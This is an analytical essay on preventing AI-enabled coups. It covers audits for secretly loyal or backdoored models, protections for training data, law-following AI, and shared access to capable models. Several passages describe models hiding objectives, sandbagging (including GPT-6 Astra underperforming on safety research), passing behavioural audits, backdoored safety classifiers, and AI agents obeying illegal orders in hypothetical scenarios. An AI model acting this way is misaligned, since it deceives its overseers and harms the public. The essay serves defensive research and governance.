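The successful teams could search the training data and look for internal features that became active when the model was considering its hidden objective. The model had also learned to conceal this objective only in its role as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the objective when the teams made it write the user's next message instead.

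The experiment is better evidence for the value of access than for how often audits succeed. It involved one model, whose hidden objective concerned automated graders rather than a person. Davidson and colleagues think the method applies even more directly to secret loyalties, which seems reasonable, since those also come from deliberate training. But the team that created the model wanted to learn from the audit, while an executive trying to seize power would try much harder to make it fail. Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic could probably catch all such cases at the time, but might not always be able to.

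People can only play a game like this once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play it repeatedly. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The agents relied mainly on interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. They might do worse on a new game, because Anthropic had used this one to develop them.

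Treutlein and colleagues tested an audit closer to one a company would run. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly and, for each saboteur, put the chance that it was trying to sabotage the company above 97%.

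The automated auditor alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended to commit sabotage, but lost it when averaging scores and summarising thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. The test was also easy in one important respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. It gives little reason to think the same audit would catch a model that was trying to look innocent.

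*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger set of 56 test models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator could question each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to as much as 58% when a second AI system helped the investigator write varied prompts. Success depended greatly on how the researchers had trained the model, and the best tool helped much less with models that were harder to investigate.

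In AuditBench, tools that look inside the model did worse than the best tools for questioning it. This probably doesn't contradict the 2025 result, for two reasons. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model that often failed to make good use of the evidence its tools produced. And none of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, which had been so useful to the human teams and to Anthropic's agents, so AuditBench doesn't weaken the case for giving auditors that data.

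*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that test models with narrow loyalties could pass audits that relied only on the models' outward behaviour.

No one has publicly confirmed a secret loyalty in a deployed frontier model. The nearest case is Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, it turned out to be looking up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to Kwon and colleagues' summary, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is true, Grok 4 did not have a secret loyalty as Kwon and colleagues define it.

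Accidental loyalties still matter because they would be hard to distinguish from deliberate ones by behaviour alone. They are less dangerous, since no principal is planning to use them, but if they become common, an attacker could pass off a deliberate loyalty as a quirk of training. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that a loyalty would be less incriminating the more often its principal appears in ordinary training data. This is a problem because the people best placed to insert a loyalty include some of the most famous executives in the world.

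### Protecting the training process

Auditors look for secret loyalties after a model is trained. Several other measures would make a loyalty harder to insert, or would leave evidence if someone inserted one.

The most direct defence is to monitor the training data. Lamerton and Roger found that this reliably identified the poisoned samples behind their test loyalties, and they consider it a primary line of defence. Kwon and colleagues warn that reading the content of the data isn't enough, because harmless-looking data can also pass traits to a model. Recording where each piece of data came from and who added it is therefore useful, and Banerjee and Aarne also want auditable records of this kind. Such records are important at scale because, in research that Banerjee and Aarne cite, a small, roughly constant number of malicious documents could backdoor both small and much larger models.

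Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, its full change history and the logs of AI systems that helped with development. Independent auditors would be best, but if a company refuses them this access, its own staff could conduct the deeper audit while outsiders conduct a more limited one. This compromise is weakest when the model is suspected of being secretly loyal to the person who employs the internal team.

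*Separation of duties* means that no one person controls the whole development process. One team might write the model spec, a second might write the code that turns a spec into training data, a third might produce the data, and a fourth might train the model. Someone on only one of these teams would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues want different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI could do all the work. They also want several people to review any code used in development. Two conspirators could still get a change through if one wrote it and the other approved it, so it would help if people couldn't choose who reviews their code.

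A *fingerprint* protects the finished model against undetected changes. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the string. If several parties store the original string, each can later check that nobody has altered the model. The check takes little compute, but a model that was disloyal from the start will still pass it. A fingerprint is therefore useful only in combination with an audit, where it shows that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

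Davidson sorts these protections into three levels:

| | Nobody can secretly replace a deployed model | Auditors examine the trained model | A tamper-proof record covers all training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Plan B** | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Plan C** | No | Yes | No |

Davidson suspects that frontier companies are currently at Plan C. If so, better audits would not help much yet, because someone could replace the audited model with one that no auditor had seen. This is an ordinary information security problem, so he would devote only about 5% of additional machine-learning research to Plan C, with about 55% going to Plan B and 40% to Plan A. He thinks Plan A is more likely than not to be in place by the time these attacks could be catastrophic, because capable AI could help build the record-keeping. Plan B is more urgent because companies would probably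 be at that stage if superhuman AI arrived within a few years.

All of these measures have to apply to executives too. Kwon and colleagues recommend "zero-trust governance" of the training process, in which the company verifies every request for access and grants none on rank alone. Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train models to refuse to help insert secret loyalties, to review internal use for signs of tampering, and to have a team try to insert a loyalty under realistic conditions to see whether anyone notices.

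These protections slow researchers down and create logs that a court could demand as evidence, so an executive would have respectable reasons to remove them. Davidson and colleagues therefore think it is important to find versions that barely affect productivity.

### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment that arises by accident. One reason, also given in the essay on schemer motivations, is that the number of plausible principals is limited. Searching a model for any hidden goal is open-ended, but auditors can test for loyalty to a particular minister or executive by setting up realistic situations in which that person's interests are at stake, then checking whether the model behaves differently when the interests are someone else's.

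To plant a secret loyalty, an attacker has to tamper with something the developer controls, such as data, code or weights, and may leave traces there. Accidental misalignment comes from the training process itself, so there may be no suspicious change to find. A company that catches an attacker can also dismiss them and seek prosecution, which may deter others.

Competition between developers also helps guard against secret loyalties, because someone who corrupts one company's models probably hasn't corrupted its rivals'. Davidson and colleagues note that several developers with similar capabilities could supply AI systems that monitor one another in high-stakes settings.

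These are good arguments that secret loyalties are an easier problem than accidental misalignment, but the problem could still be too hard for the defences that companies have. The arguments are also much stronger for a junior employee than for a chief executive. A junior employee who inserts a loyalty has to get past reviewers, avoid the logs and worry about prison, while a chief executive may be able to choose the reviewers, restrict the logs and decide which names the auditors test. Someone who expects to control the courts also has less reason to fear prison.

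The essay also points out that an attacker who knows how the audits work can keep revising the attack until it gets through. Davidson suggests that companies may need to keep some audit details secret, and that defenders should be able to act last, after the attacker has committed to a model. Both ideas make sense against outsiders and ordinary employees, but they are harder to apply to an executive who is entitled to read every internal document, unless the secret part of the audit belongs to an outside organisation.

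An outside organisation auditing AI systems for secret loyalties would need sufficiently capable AI of its own. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors could fail because their systems are weaker than the leading developer's, even if detecting a loyalty is no harder in principle than inserting one. A single national project could not rely on auditing itself, because the AI systems conducting the audits might be disloyal too.

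The length of the lead therefore matters greatly. At today's pace, a developer three months behind probably has models good enough to check the leader's. At nine times that pace, its models could be too weak to do so, just as automated research makes loyalties easier to insert. Defenders seem to have the advantage against most attackers today. Whether they keep it against a leading company's own executives depends on outsiders securing access and comparable AI before the takeoff begins.

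### The five-part research agenda

Kwon and colleagues propose five lines of technical work. The first is to build *model organisms*, test models with known loyalties that researchers can study safely. Lamerton and Roger built models at three sizes, but only with narrow loyalties, and some of the AuditBench models are loyal to a country. It is still unclear whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty, which is the most important question for forecasting the risk. The work has an obvious danger, as a reader of the summary pointed out. One of its authors replied that researchers could build such models and publish their findings without describing how they made them.

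Next, Kwon and colleagues want researchers to test existing defences on secret loyalties. AuditBench is a start, and its models are public, so others can compare their tools on them. Researchers still have few reliable success rates. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately performed badly, but it used ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often the methods would work. Several techniques looked promising only after the team knew which models were sandbagging. At the end of 2025, people were still the best detectors. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government pay for larger exercises, in which intelligence agencies would test developers' security and private companies would try to poison frontier models.

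The third direction is to find out which attacks are feasible. Researchers have demonstrated several of the components separately, but it is uncertain whether combining them would produce a secretly loyal AI that pursues a goal across many situations. This work is valuable largely because developers can learn from it which protections they need to build early. For example, if defenders can succeed only with a complete record of the training data, companies would have to start keeping that record well before the danger arrives.

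Fourth, Kwon and colleagues ask whether attackers could corrupt the safety systems themselves. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI, and the summary cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a model that screens for harmful requests and answers. If a government buys its monitor from the company it is monitoring, an attacker who compromises that company could corrupt both the monitor and the models it checks. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments get their evaluation tools from an independent source.

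The last direction, finding and removing loyalties in a finished model, has seen the most technical progress, nearly all of it on backdoors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on a narrow subject changes its internal activity even on unrelated text, and that simple tools can recover the subject from the change. The method requires a copy of the model from before that training, which an outside auditor, unlike the developer, might not have.

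*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that works without knowing the trigger in advance. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still plausibly be almost 20%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have. In September, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presented a method that can identify the kind of prompt that triggers a backdoor without triggering it, which is useful when the hidden behaviour might be dangerous.

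Methods for removing backdoors have also improved. Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably eliminate a backdoor, but the Compositional Threat Analysis paper cites a specialised method that helped in the tested models even when the defenders didn't know the trigger. None of these results shows that these tools would find or remove a loyalty that has no trigger. The research community is small but growing. Apart Research held a hackathon on secret loyalties in July, which produced *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, and the training programme MATS has a group working on the subject under Lamerton and Kwon.

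## Requiring AI systems to follow the law

Even an AI system with no secret loyalty could help a head of state stage a coup if it obeys whoever runs the agency that uses it. Law-following AI is designed to refuse illegal actions even when its user or owner orders them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that the law should require this of AI agents in high-stakes work, above all where they replace government officials. They define AI agents as systems that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert.

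### Which laws, and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws should bind an AI agent, but they think the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, along with basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), matter much more than niche areas. They are also open to letting an agent sometimes take an action that it thinks may be illegal. An official or an AI agency that had to be certain about the law before acting would get very little done.

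Many earlier writers assumed that engineers would have to translate a few legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is unnecessary, because language models can read statutes and judgments directly and consult lawyers in hard cases. They cite a benchmark called LegalBench, on which GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time, but the tested models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since those tests, and an agent that can look up a statute doesn't need to remember it. Legal skill is probably no longer the main obstacle, since an agent can understand that an order is illegal and still carry it out.

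O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent like that an *AI henchman*. It is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when that is useful, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. People obey the law partly out of fear of punishment and partly out of respect for the law, and a henchman lacks that respect. It also has no selfish reason to testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence.

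*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes law-following AI only as "plausibly desirable". That seems about right, since much depends on how an agent would decide what the law requires.

### Duties without personhood

Legal systems usually impose duties on legal persons, such as people and companies, which also have rights. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a narrower category for AI agents, the *legal actor*. The law would treat a legal actor as capable of its own actions and impose duties on it, but would not have to give it any rights.

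O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law already gives some entities rights without the usual duties. It protects young children, people in comas and even some rivers, while imposing fewer duties on them than on a competent adult, or none. If an entity can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour, they see no reason why it couldn't have duties without rights. The historical precedent is slavery, which they mention for completeness and reject as a model. They also acknowledge that people may be tempted to grant AI agents rights once the agents are important to the economy. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) offers a less troubling analogy from Spanish law, which recognises certain "entities without legal personality".

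Intent is harder to deal with, because many acts are crimes only if the person meant to do them, and it is controversial whether an AI system can intend anything. For their examples, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a human who took similar actions would probably be breaking the law. They think several approaches could work but haven't chosen one. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests that legislators may need to amend some laws.

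Employers have to pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, under a doctrine called *respondeat superior*, and some scholars would extend this liability to the owners of AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues do not object to this but think it offers weak protection where the stakes are highest. Liability applies after the harm, and immunity rules often shield governments and their officials.

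Holding owners liable for their AI agents also requires the law to treat those agents as something like legal actors. *Respondeat superior* applies only if the employee has committed a tort, so a court would first have to be able to find that the AI agent did something wrongful.

### Replacing human refusal

O'Keefe and colleagues describe one scenario, set in 2032, in which a president is losing her race for re-election. Through an AI adviser, she secretly orders a team of military AI agents that specialises in cyber operations to act against her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and make the attack look like the work of foreign hackers. A human soldier would have had a duty to disobey that order, even if the president were immune from prosecution. The agents have no such duty, and nobody has designed them to act as if they did.

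A state could lose much of its protection against illegal orders if copies of one AI model replaced its officials. Suppose an illegal order has to pass through 20 officials, each of whom would carry it out with 90% probability. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If they were replaced by 20 copies of a model that has a 90% chance of accepting the order, and the copies all reasoned alike, the order would go through 90% of the time. To provide the same protection as the officials, the model would have to refuse with about 88% probability.

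Real officials watch each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and the human figure is too optimistic. But the same dependence could help a state with law-following AI. If everyone knows beforehand that the AI will refuse, a plotter will find it much harder to convince officers that the coup will succeed. This is a good reason to publish the rules that government AI follows and its test results.

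Human refusal also makes orders public, as it did when two officials left office in 1973 rather than carry out Nixon's order. An AI system's refusal might not, since models may be barred from reporting it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, forbids models to act as enforcers of law or morality, including by whistleblowing. If a model refused without telling anyone else, a president could try another system. If the agency automatically logged every refusal where a court or legislature could inspect it, the order might still be discovered, and the model wouldn't have to decide whom to tell.

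### A president orders an agency to ignore a court

Suppose AI agents run the national agency that pays grants to regional governments. The president freezes grants to regions the opposition governs. A court finds the freeze unlawful and orders the agency to pay this quarter's grants within two days. The president tells the agency to ignore the ruling and attaches a memo in which government lawyers argue that the court had no jurisdiction.

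An AI that follows the president's instructions withholds the money. If the president also asks for a letter assuring the court that payment is on its way, the AI writes it. Nobody resigns, and the regions find out only when the money doesn't arrive.

An AI that follows the letter of the law pays this quarter's grants because the ruling plainly covers them, but withholds next quarter's because the ruling doesn't mention them. If the president reissues the freeze under an emergency statute, the AI treats it as a new order and obeys until the court rules again. It never openly defies a judge, but the regions could spend a year in court to get a few months of funding.

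A law-following AI that defers to courts pays the grants and tells the president why. It treats the lawyers' memo as grounds for an appeal, which it can help draft, and it still carries out the president's other lawful orders. When the president reissues the freeze, the AI checks whether the new version does what the court has already forbidden. It keeps paying the grants if so, and asks the court if it can't tell.

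| What happens next | Follows instructions | Follows the letter | Defers to courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government appeals, but the ruling stays in force | Withholds | Pays this quarter only | Pays |
| The president reissues the freeze under another statute | Withholds | Withholds | Pays, or asks the court |
| A higher court suspends the ruling | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| The president replaces the higher court's judges, who uphold the freeze | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |

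The last row is the most worrying. Deference to courts is valuable only while the courts are independent, and a leader engaged in backsliding will try to capture them. But deference still forces the leader to capture the courts first, which takes time and happens in public, and the opposition keeps its funding in the meantime.

Deference also gives judges a lot of power. A single trial judge in league with plotters could order the agency to cut off the elected government. Quick appeals would help. The agency could also comply immediately only with orders whose effects can be reversed, and wait for a higher court before complying with others. The government could reverse these grants, for example, by deducting them from future ones. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how an agent should work out its obligations when the law is uncertain, so this is only one possible answer.

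### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The leading developers have already adopted parts of the idea. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

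The reorganisation gave the spec new headings, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. The table's rules on red lines, unlawful orders and testing come from the October 2025 text.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| **Illegitimate power** | Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately | Red lines cover persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic processes |
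| **Unlawful orders** | Compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters | Models operate within applicable law, consistent with the red lines |
| **The developer's own authority** | Claude should refuse Anthropic too, but not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI | OpenAI writes the top-level rules, and models support correction and shutdown |
| **Models covered** | General-access models | Red lines cover every deployment, but OpenAI sees a use for unrestricted models in safety testing |

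Anthropic's passage on power is the more direct of the two. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, singles out the passage's treatment of conscientious objection, including the sentence "This is true even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." Because the passage's test is legitimacy, Claude could in principle refuse to withhold the grants even after the president had packed the higher court, but it would have to judge for itself that the new court was illegitimate.

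OpenAI deliberately avoids training models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that doing so would put OpenAI in the position of adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. OpenAI prefers a chain of command in which root-level rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the application developer's instructions, and the user's instructions.

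In the grants example, the agency would probably count as the developer. The October 2025 Spec puts "Comply with applicable laws" at the system level, above developers, so under the Spec a GPT model should refuse to ignore the ruling. OpenAI can override system-level rules with a system message, but nobody can override root-level rules in a message, and the Spec lists breaking the law among the things that root-level rules mostly exist to prevent. It is therefore unclear how much protection the Spec provides against OpenAI's own executives. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on applicable law when explaining the purpose of root-level rules.

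Under the older Spec, models should also do nothing when two root-level rules conflict. This is usually a sensible default, but if an agency does nothing, the grants stay frozen, which is what the president wanted. A government would need to work out which kind of inaction is safe for each important task.

Both companies can also retrain a model that refuses. OpenAI now requires its models to support oversight and correction, and to flag evidence that someone has compromised the oversight. It has good reason to, since a model might resist correction because it has a bad goal. But this also means that a refusal protects against an executive only if that executive can't quietly order a more obedient version.

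### How reliably models refuse

Written rules are only useful if models follow them. O'Keefe and colleagues say it is unclear how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's deployed systems obey the law. They cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 from early 2025, in which the model refused 85% to 99% of requests that broke the rules, depending on the test, and complied with 71% to 85% of the requests it should have accepted.

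Those numbers come from an old model and mainly measure whether it would produce forbidden content, but they still illustrate two problems for a government. First, an agency that rejected 15% of lawful orders would be close to useless, and officials would soon demand a version that refused less. Second, a 99% refusal rate is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 differently worded attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success.

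A test directly relevant to coups would put a model in charge of a realistic task lasting days, in which an official with real authority gives it an order. Researchers could write the scenarios in pairs that differ in one legal fact, such as whether a higher court has suspended a ruling. A model that follows the law well would comply only when the order is lawful, while one that avoids politics would refuse in both scenarios. They would also have to check the quality of the model's work, because a model that quietly underperformed for a lawful government, the way GPT-6 Astra did on safety research, could be as dangerous as one that obeyed an unlawful government.

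### Unclear laws and lawful power grabs

The most obvious objection is that the law is least clear in a constitutional crisis. Honest lawyers can disagree about disputed elections and emergency powers. But plotters also tend to need some plainly illegal acts, such as killing an opponent or arresting legislators without charge. An AI that refused only the obvious cases would still deny them a lot of help.

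A leader could try to avoid the obvious cases by breaking a plan into small steps. Suppose an agent accepts any order it considers at most 10% likely to be illegal, and a plan has ten steps that it rates at exactly 10%. The agent would approve every step, but if the risks are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is illegal. The agent would need to assess the plan as a whole, which is difficult if the leader gives each step to a different agency. OpenAI's new Spec says that models shouldn't get around prohibitions by delegation or indirect action. This rule addresses evasion by the model, but it helps less when the leader has divided the work and no model can see the whole plan.

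Leaders can also change the law. If a president's party controls the legislature and rewrites the election rules, law-following AI will administer the new rules. Davidson's examples of Venezuela and Hungary suggest that this is the more likely danger in an established democracy. Requiring AI to follow the law as of an earlier date would stop such a leader, but it would also stop every future majority from changing the law for good reasons. Legislators could limit this requirement to a few rules, such as the obligation to hold elections, and make updating those rules in AI systems as hard as amending a constitution.

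Existing laws were also written for a world of limited human labour. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems do so at superhuman speed or scale. For instance, a law-following AI inspector might have no grounds to refuse the tax audits of opposition donors described earlier. Legislators would have to write new limits on selective enforcement before AI gives agencies virtually unlimited staff.

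### Secret loyalties and false information

An AI system that follows the law might still help an executive insert a secret loyalty into a model, because it is not clearly illegal for a company to train its own model to favour its chief executive. Selling that model to an army with false assurances might be fraud, but the AI system that did the training could be several steps removed from the sale. Developers would therefore still need the separate rule against helping with secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues call for, and audits to check that models had learned it.

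The agent in the grants example also depends on others to tell it what the courts have decided. If the president's staff control its sources, they can give it a forged order from the higher court suspending the ruling, and even the version that defers to courts will withhold the money. Courts could reduce this risk by signing their orders cryptographically, so that an agent could verify their source. They would also need a channel to the agent that the executive couldn't block, because the easiest deception might be to hide the original ruling.

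Plotters could also claim that an operation is only an exercise. Under OpenAI's new Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when they see signs of a simulation, unless someone explicitly instructs them otherwise. This exception is reasonable for software testing, but it would be dangerous in an army, where the person declaring an exercise might be the one planning the coup. Armed forces could require someone outside that person's chain of command to confirm that the operation is an exercise.

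### Unjust laws and political judgment

Dictatorships have laws too, and a police force of law-following AI could enforce persecution efficiently. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is an especially attractive standard in a democratic society, because voters have some control over it but none over a company's values. That argument doesn't apply in a dictatorship. OpenAI's 2025 Spec addresses this by putting the company's red lines above local law, so that a model may refuse a request that a national law permits. This seems better than treating every statute alike, though it makes a private company the judge of which laws are too unjust to follow.

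In a coup, the AI's user wants something that most other people don't, and the law is one of the few standards that both sides had accepted beforehand. A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an introduction to an early version of the proposal, objected that an AI that does what people want will follow an obviously good law anyway, but this assumes that everyone wants the same thing.

Refusal necessarily makes AI a political actor to some extent. While human officials can still do the work, an AI that refuses has about as much power as a civil servant who resigns. Once a government can't operate without AI, a refusal is closer to a veto, and a mistaken one could paralyse an elected government in an emergency. Deferring to courts reduces the problem, because a human institution with an appeals process makes the decisive judgment. Anthropic's legitimacy standard leaves more to the model's judgment,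 which makes refusals harder to predict, but the standard might still work after the courts have been captured or shut down.

A government agency's AI should probably defer to courts but refuse a short public list of acts, such as cancelling an election, even if a court approves them. In every case, the AI should only refuse to act, and never intervene. An AI that detained the president to uphold the constitution would need far better judgment than one that refused to detain the legislature, and a plotter could exploit it by convincing it that the president was the traitor.

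### Company policy, purchasing rules or statute

O'Keefe and colleagues expect demand for AI henchmen, agents that would break the law for their principals, because every legal constraint limits what an agent can do for them. If they are right, developers will have some commercial reason to offer such agents, and voluntary rules may weaken as competition increases.

Company policy is still the quickest way to require AI systems to follow the law, and the only one that has produced rules as specific as Anthropic's. But companies can change their policies. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is obviously too early for Anthropic to make its constitution difficult to amend, which is hard to dispute given how little anyone knows about writing one. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as an alignment tool rather than a source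 of legal liability, so outsiders may have no remedy if Anthropic departs from it. Lawfare has objected to the word "constitution" on similar grounds, since a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule.

Exemptions from an AI company's rules for its models may matter more than amendments to those rules. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* covers mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Armies and intelligence agencies are the customers whose commands matter most in a coup, and a model built for one of them might well be one of these specialised models.

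Governments could instead write the requirement into their purchasing rules. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before entrusting them with government power. A purchasing rule could demand this for every model, including the specialised ones. The "any lawful use" term that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic is different, because it stops a supplier from adding its own restrictions but doesn't make the model refuse an unlawful order. However, the executive branch usually writes the contracts, and the rule is meant to restrain that branch. A legislature could address this by refusing to fund AI agents that an independent body hasn't tested.

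A statute would be the hardest for a president to undo alone. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest fines and liability for many private uses, but for government use they favour requiring proof that an agent follows the law before anyone may deploy it. They also raise the possibility of technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure.

Most of the early bills they describe took the liability approach. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 defined critical harms to include serious damage that a model caused through conduct that would be a crime for a human, and bills introduced in New York and Illinois in early 2025 used similar definitions. A draft of the EU's code of practice listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers should consider when assessing risk. These measures were aimed at developers whose models cause harm, and none would have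 specified what an AI-run agency should do when the president and a court disagree.

A legislature can most easily require AI systems to follow the law while agencies still employ enough people to do the work themselves. If a system fails its test of legal compliance, the agency can wait for a better one. Once the human staff have gone, the legislature would have to choose between a system that might obey illegal orders and an agency that doesn't function.

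## Sharing access and dividing control

An AI system that refuses illegal orders protects a state only until someone replaces it with one that obeys. If other people have equally capable AI, they can resist a plotter who has an obedient model. Requiring several people to approve important decisions may also prevent the plotter from deploying that model in the first place.

### Who should have access

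Wider access helps because defending against AI increasingly requires AI. Cotra compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. An auditor needs a good model to look for secret loyalties, and a network's owner needs one to find a flaw before an attacker does.

But anyone who gets a powerful tool could also misuse it. Davidson and colleagues think a dangerous capability is most useful for a coup when only one actor has it. As more people get it, the risk of a coup falls, but the risk from terrorists and foreign adversaries rises. Keeping it from everyone also carries a coup risk, because the first person to get around the safeguards would have exclusive access.

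As a rough calculation, suppose each holder of a dangerous tool has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for a catastrophic attack in a given year. The yearly risk of an attack is about 0.5% if 50 organisations have the tool and about 63% if 10,000 users have it. The protection against coups probably doesn't grow in the same way, because the first few dozen holders can already notice a plot and oppose it. Limited sharing could therefore be a compromise that brings most of the protection against coups with a small part of the attack risk, provided that some of the holders are independent of the plotter and powerful enough to act.

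Wide access to hacking models might also let a small group outside government disable the vote count and the police radio on election night. The group would need fewer skilled people than before and much less time. It would still have no soldiers and no claim to office, so it is more likely to cause a crisis than to take over a country. The greater danger is that an official uses the crisis, or arranges it, to invoke emergency powers.

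### Different rules for different capabilities

Davidson and colleagues would share some capabilities much more widely than others.

**Military research** should stay restricted, with both the executive and the legislature supervising it, as with weapons factories. Evaluators could initially judge when to increase oversight by tracking how good AI is at AI research. AI research is entirely digital, so AI will probably master it before weapons research, and might then improve at weapons research very quickly. METR and others already measure AI's ability to do AI research, but a fast takeoff would leave little time between the warning and the danger.

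**Cyber capabilities** should go first to people who protect critical systems, including AI developers, armed forces and the bodies that oversee developers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed a similar order in April, but its launch partners were companies and a software foundation, with no legislature or auditor among them. Finding a flaw takes the same work whether the finder plans to fix it or exploit it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that several people oversee the search, so that no one person is alone in knowing about an important flaw. Within an AI company, they would exclude executives and staff who do the final stages of training, since both are well placed to insert a secret loyalty.

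**AI research capabilities** should be available to employees on several teams, to auditors and to government institutes that test AI. No team or small group of executives should have much better models than these people have, or much more computing power to run them. Otherwise, that group could learn to hide loyalties in models faster than anyone else learned to find them. People who study secret loyalties also have to build disloyal models, so banning suspicious research wouldn't work. A company could log such projects and compare them with each person's official duties, or require several people to approve them. Davidson and colleagues want stricter checks on projects that use a lot of compute. Someone would have to add up the compute used by small projects, because a plotter could split a large project into pieces to avoid those checks.

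AI systems that give **strategic advice** should be available to the public wherever possible. Davidson and colleagues see little chance of catastrophe from sharing them, unless AI becomes so persuasive that giving everyone access would be destabilising. If a developer withholds such a system, its board, many of its employees, auditors, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign governments should get the same access as its executives and the head of state. If that is too risky, they should at least be able to read the system's logs.

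The advice on strategy is the easiest to follow now, since the public already seems to get about as much help with strategy as the organisations Anthropic vets. The advice on AI research is harder to follow, because companies treat their research tools as trade secrets.

### Cotra's proposal that companies sell what they use

In June 2026 Cotra suggested a much simpler rule requiring AI companies to sell anyone access to any model they use internally. Nobody would have to decide which capabilities are dangerous or which outsiders to trust. The rule would also directly address coup scenarios in which a company keeps its best system to itself.

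The rule would need to be detailed to work. Developers train many experimental versions of a model and discard most of them, so a regulator would have to define when internal testing becomes use and set a deadline for selling the model after that. If AI progress were nine times as fast as before automation, a company that could wait 30 days before selling a model would keep a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

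Equal access to a model also doesn't give people equal power. Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies and sells 5% of that capacity, split evenly among 100 customers. Each customer can run 500 copies, while the company runs 950,000. The company could also technically obey the rule by charging a price that nobody would pay. To prevent this, a regulator would have to control prices or reserve part of the company's computing power for outsiders, either of which would be far more intrusive than the original proposal.

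Applying the rule to helpful-only models, which comply with harmful requests, would let criminals buy them, but exempting them would leave insiders with the versions most useful in a coup. Davidson and colleagues suggest that companies could avoid keeping such models. A company could make one for a particular safety test and perhaps delete it afterwards.

Cotra says a third party would have to check that companies comply. An inspector could compare fingerprints of the internal and public weights, but identical weights can perform very differently when given better tools or more computation per answer. So the inspector would also have to give both versions the same tasks, and see enough of the company's data centres to know that it wasn't hiding another model.

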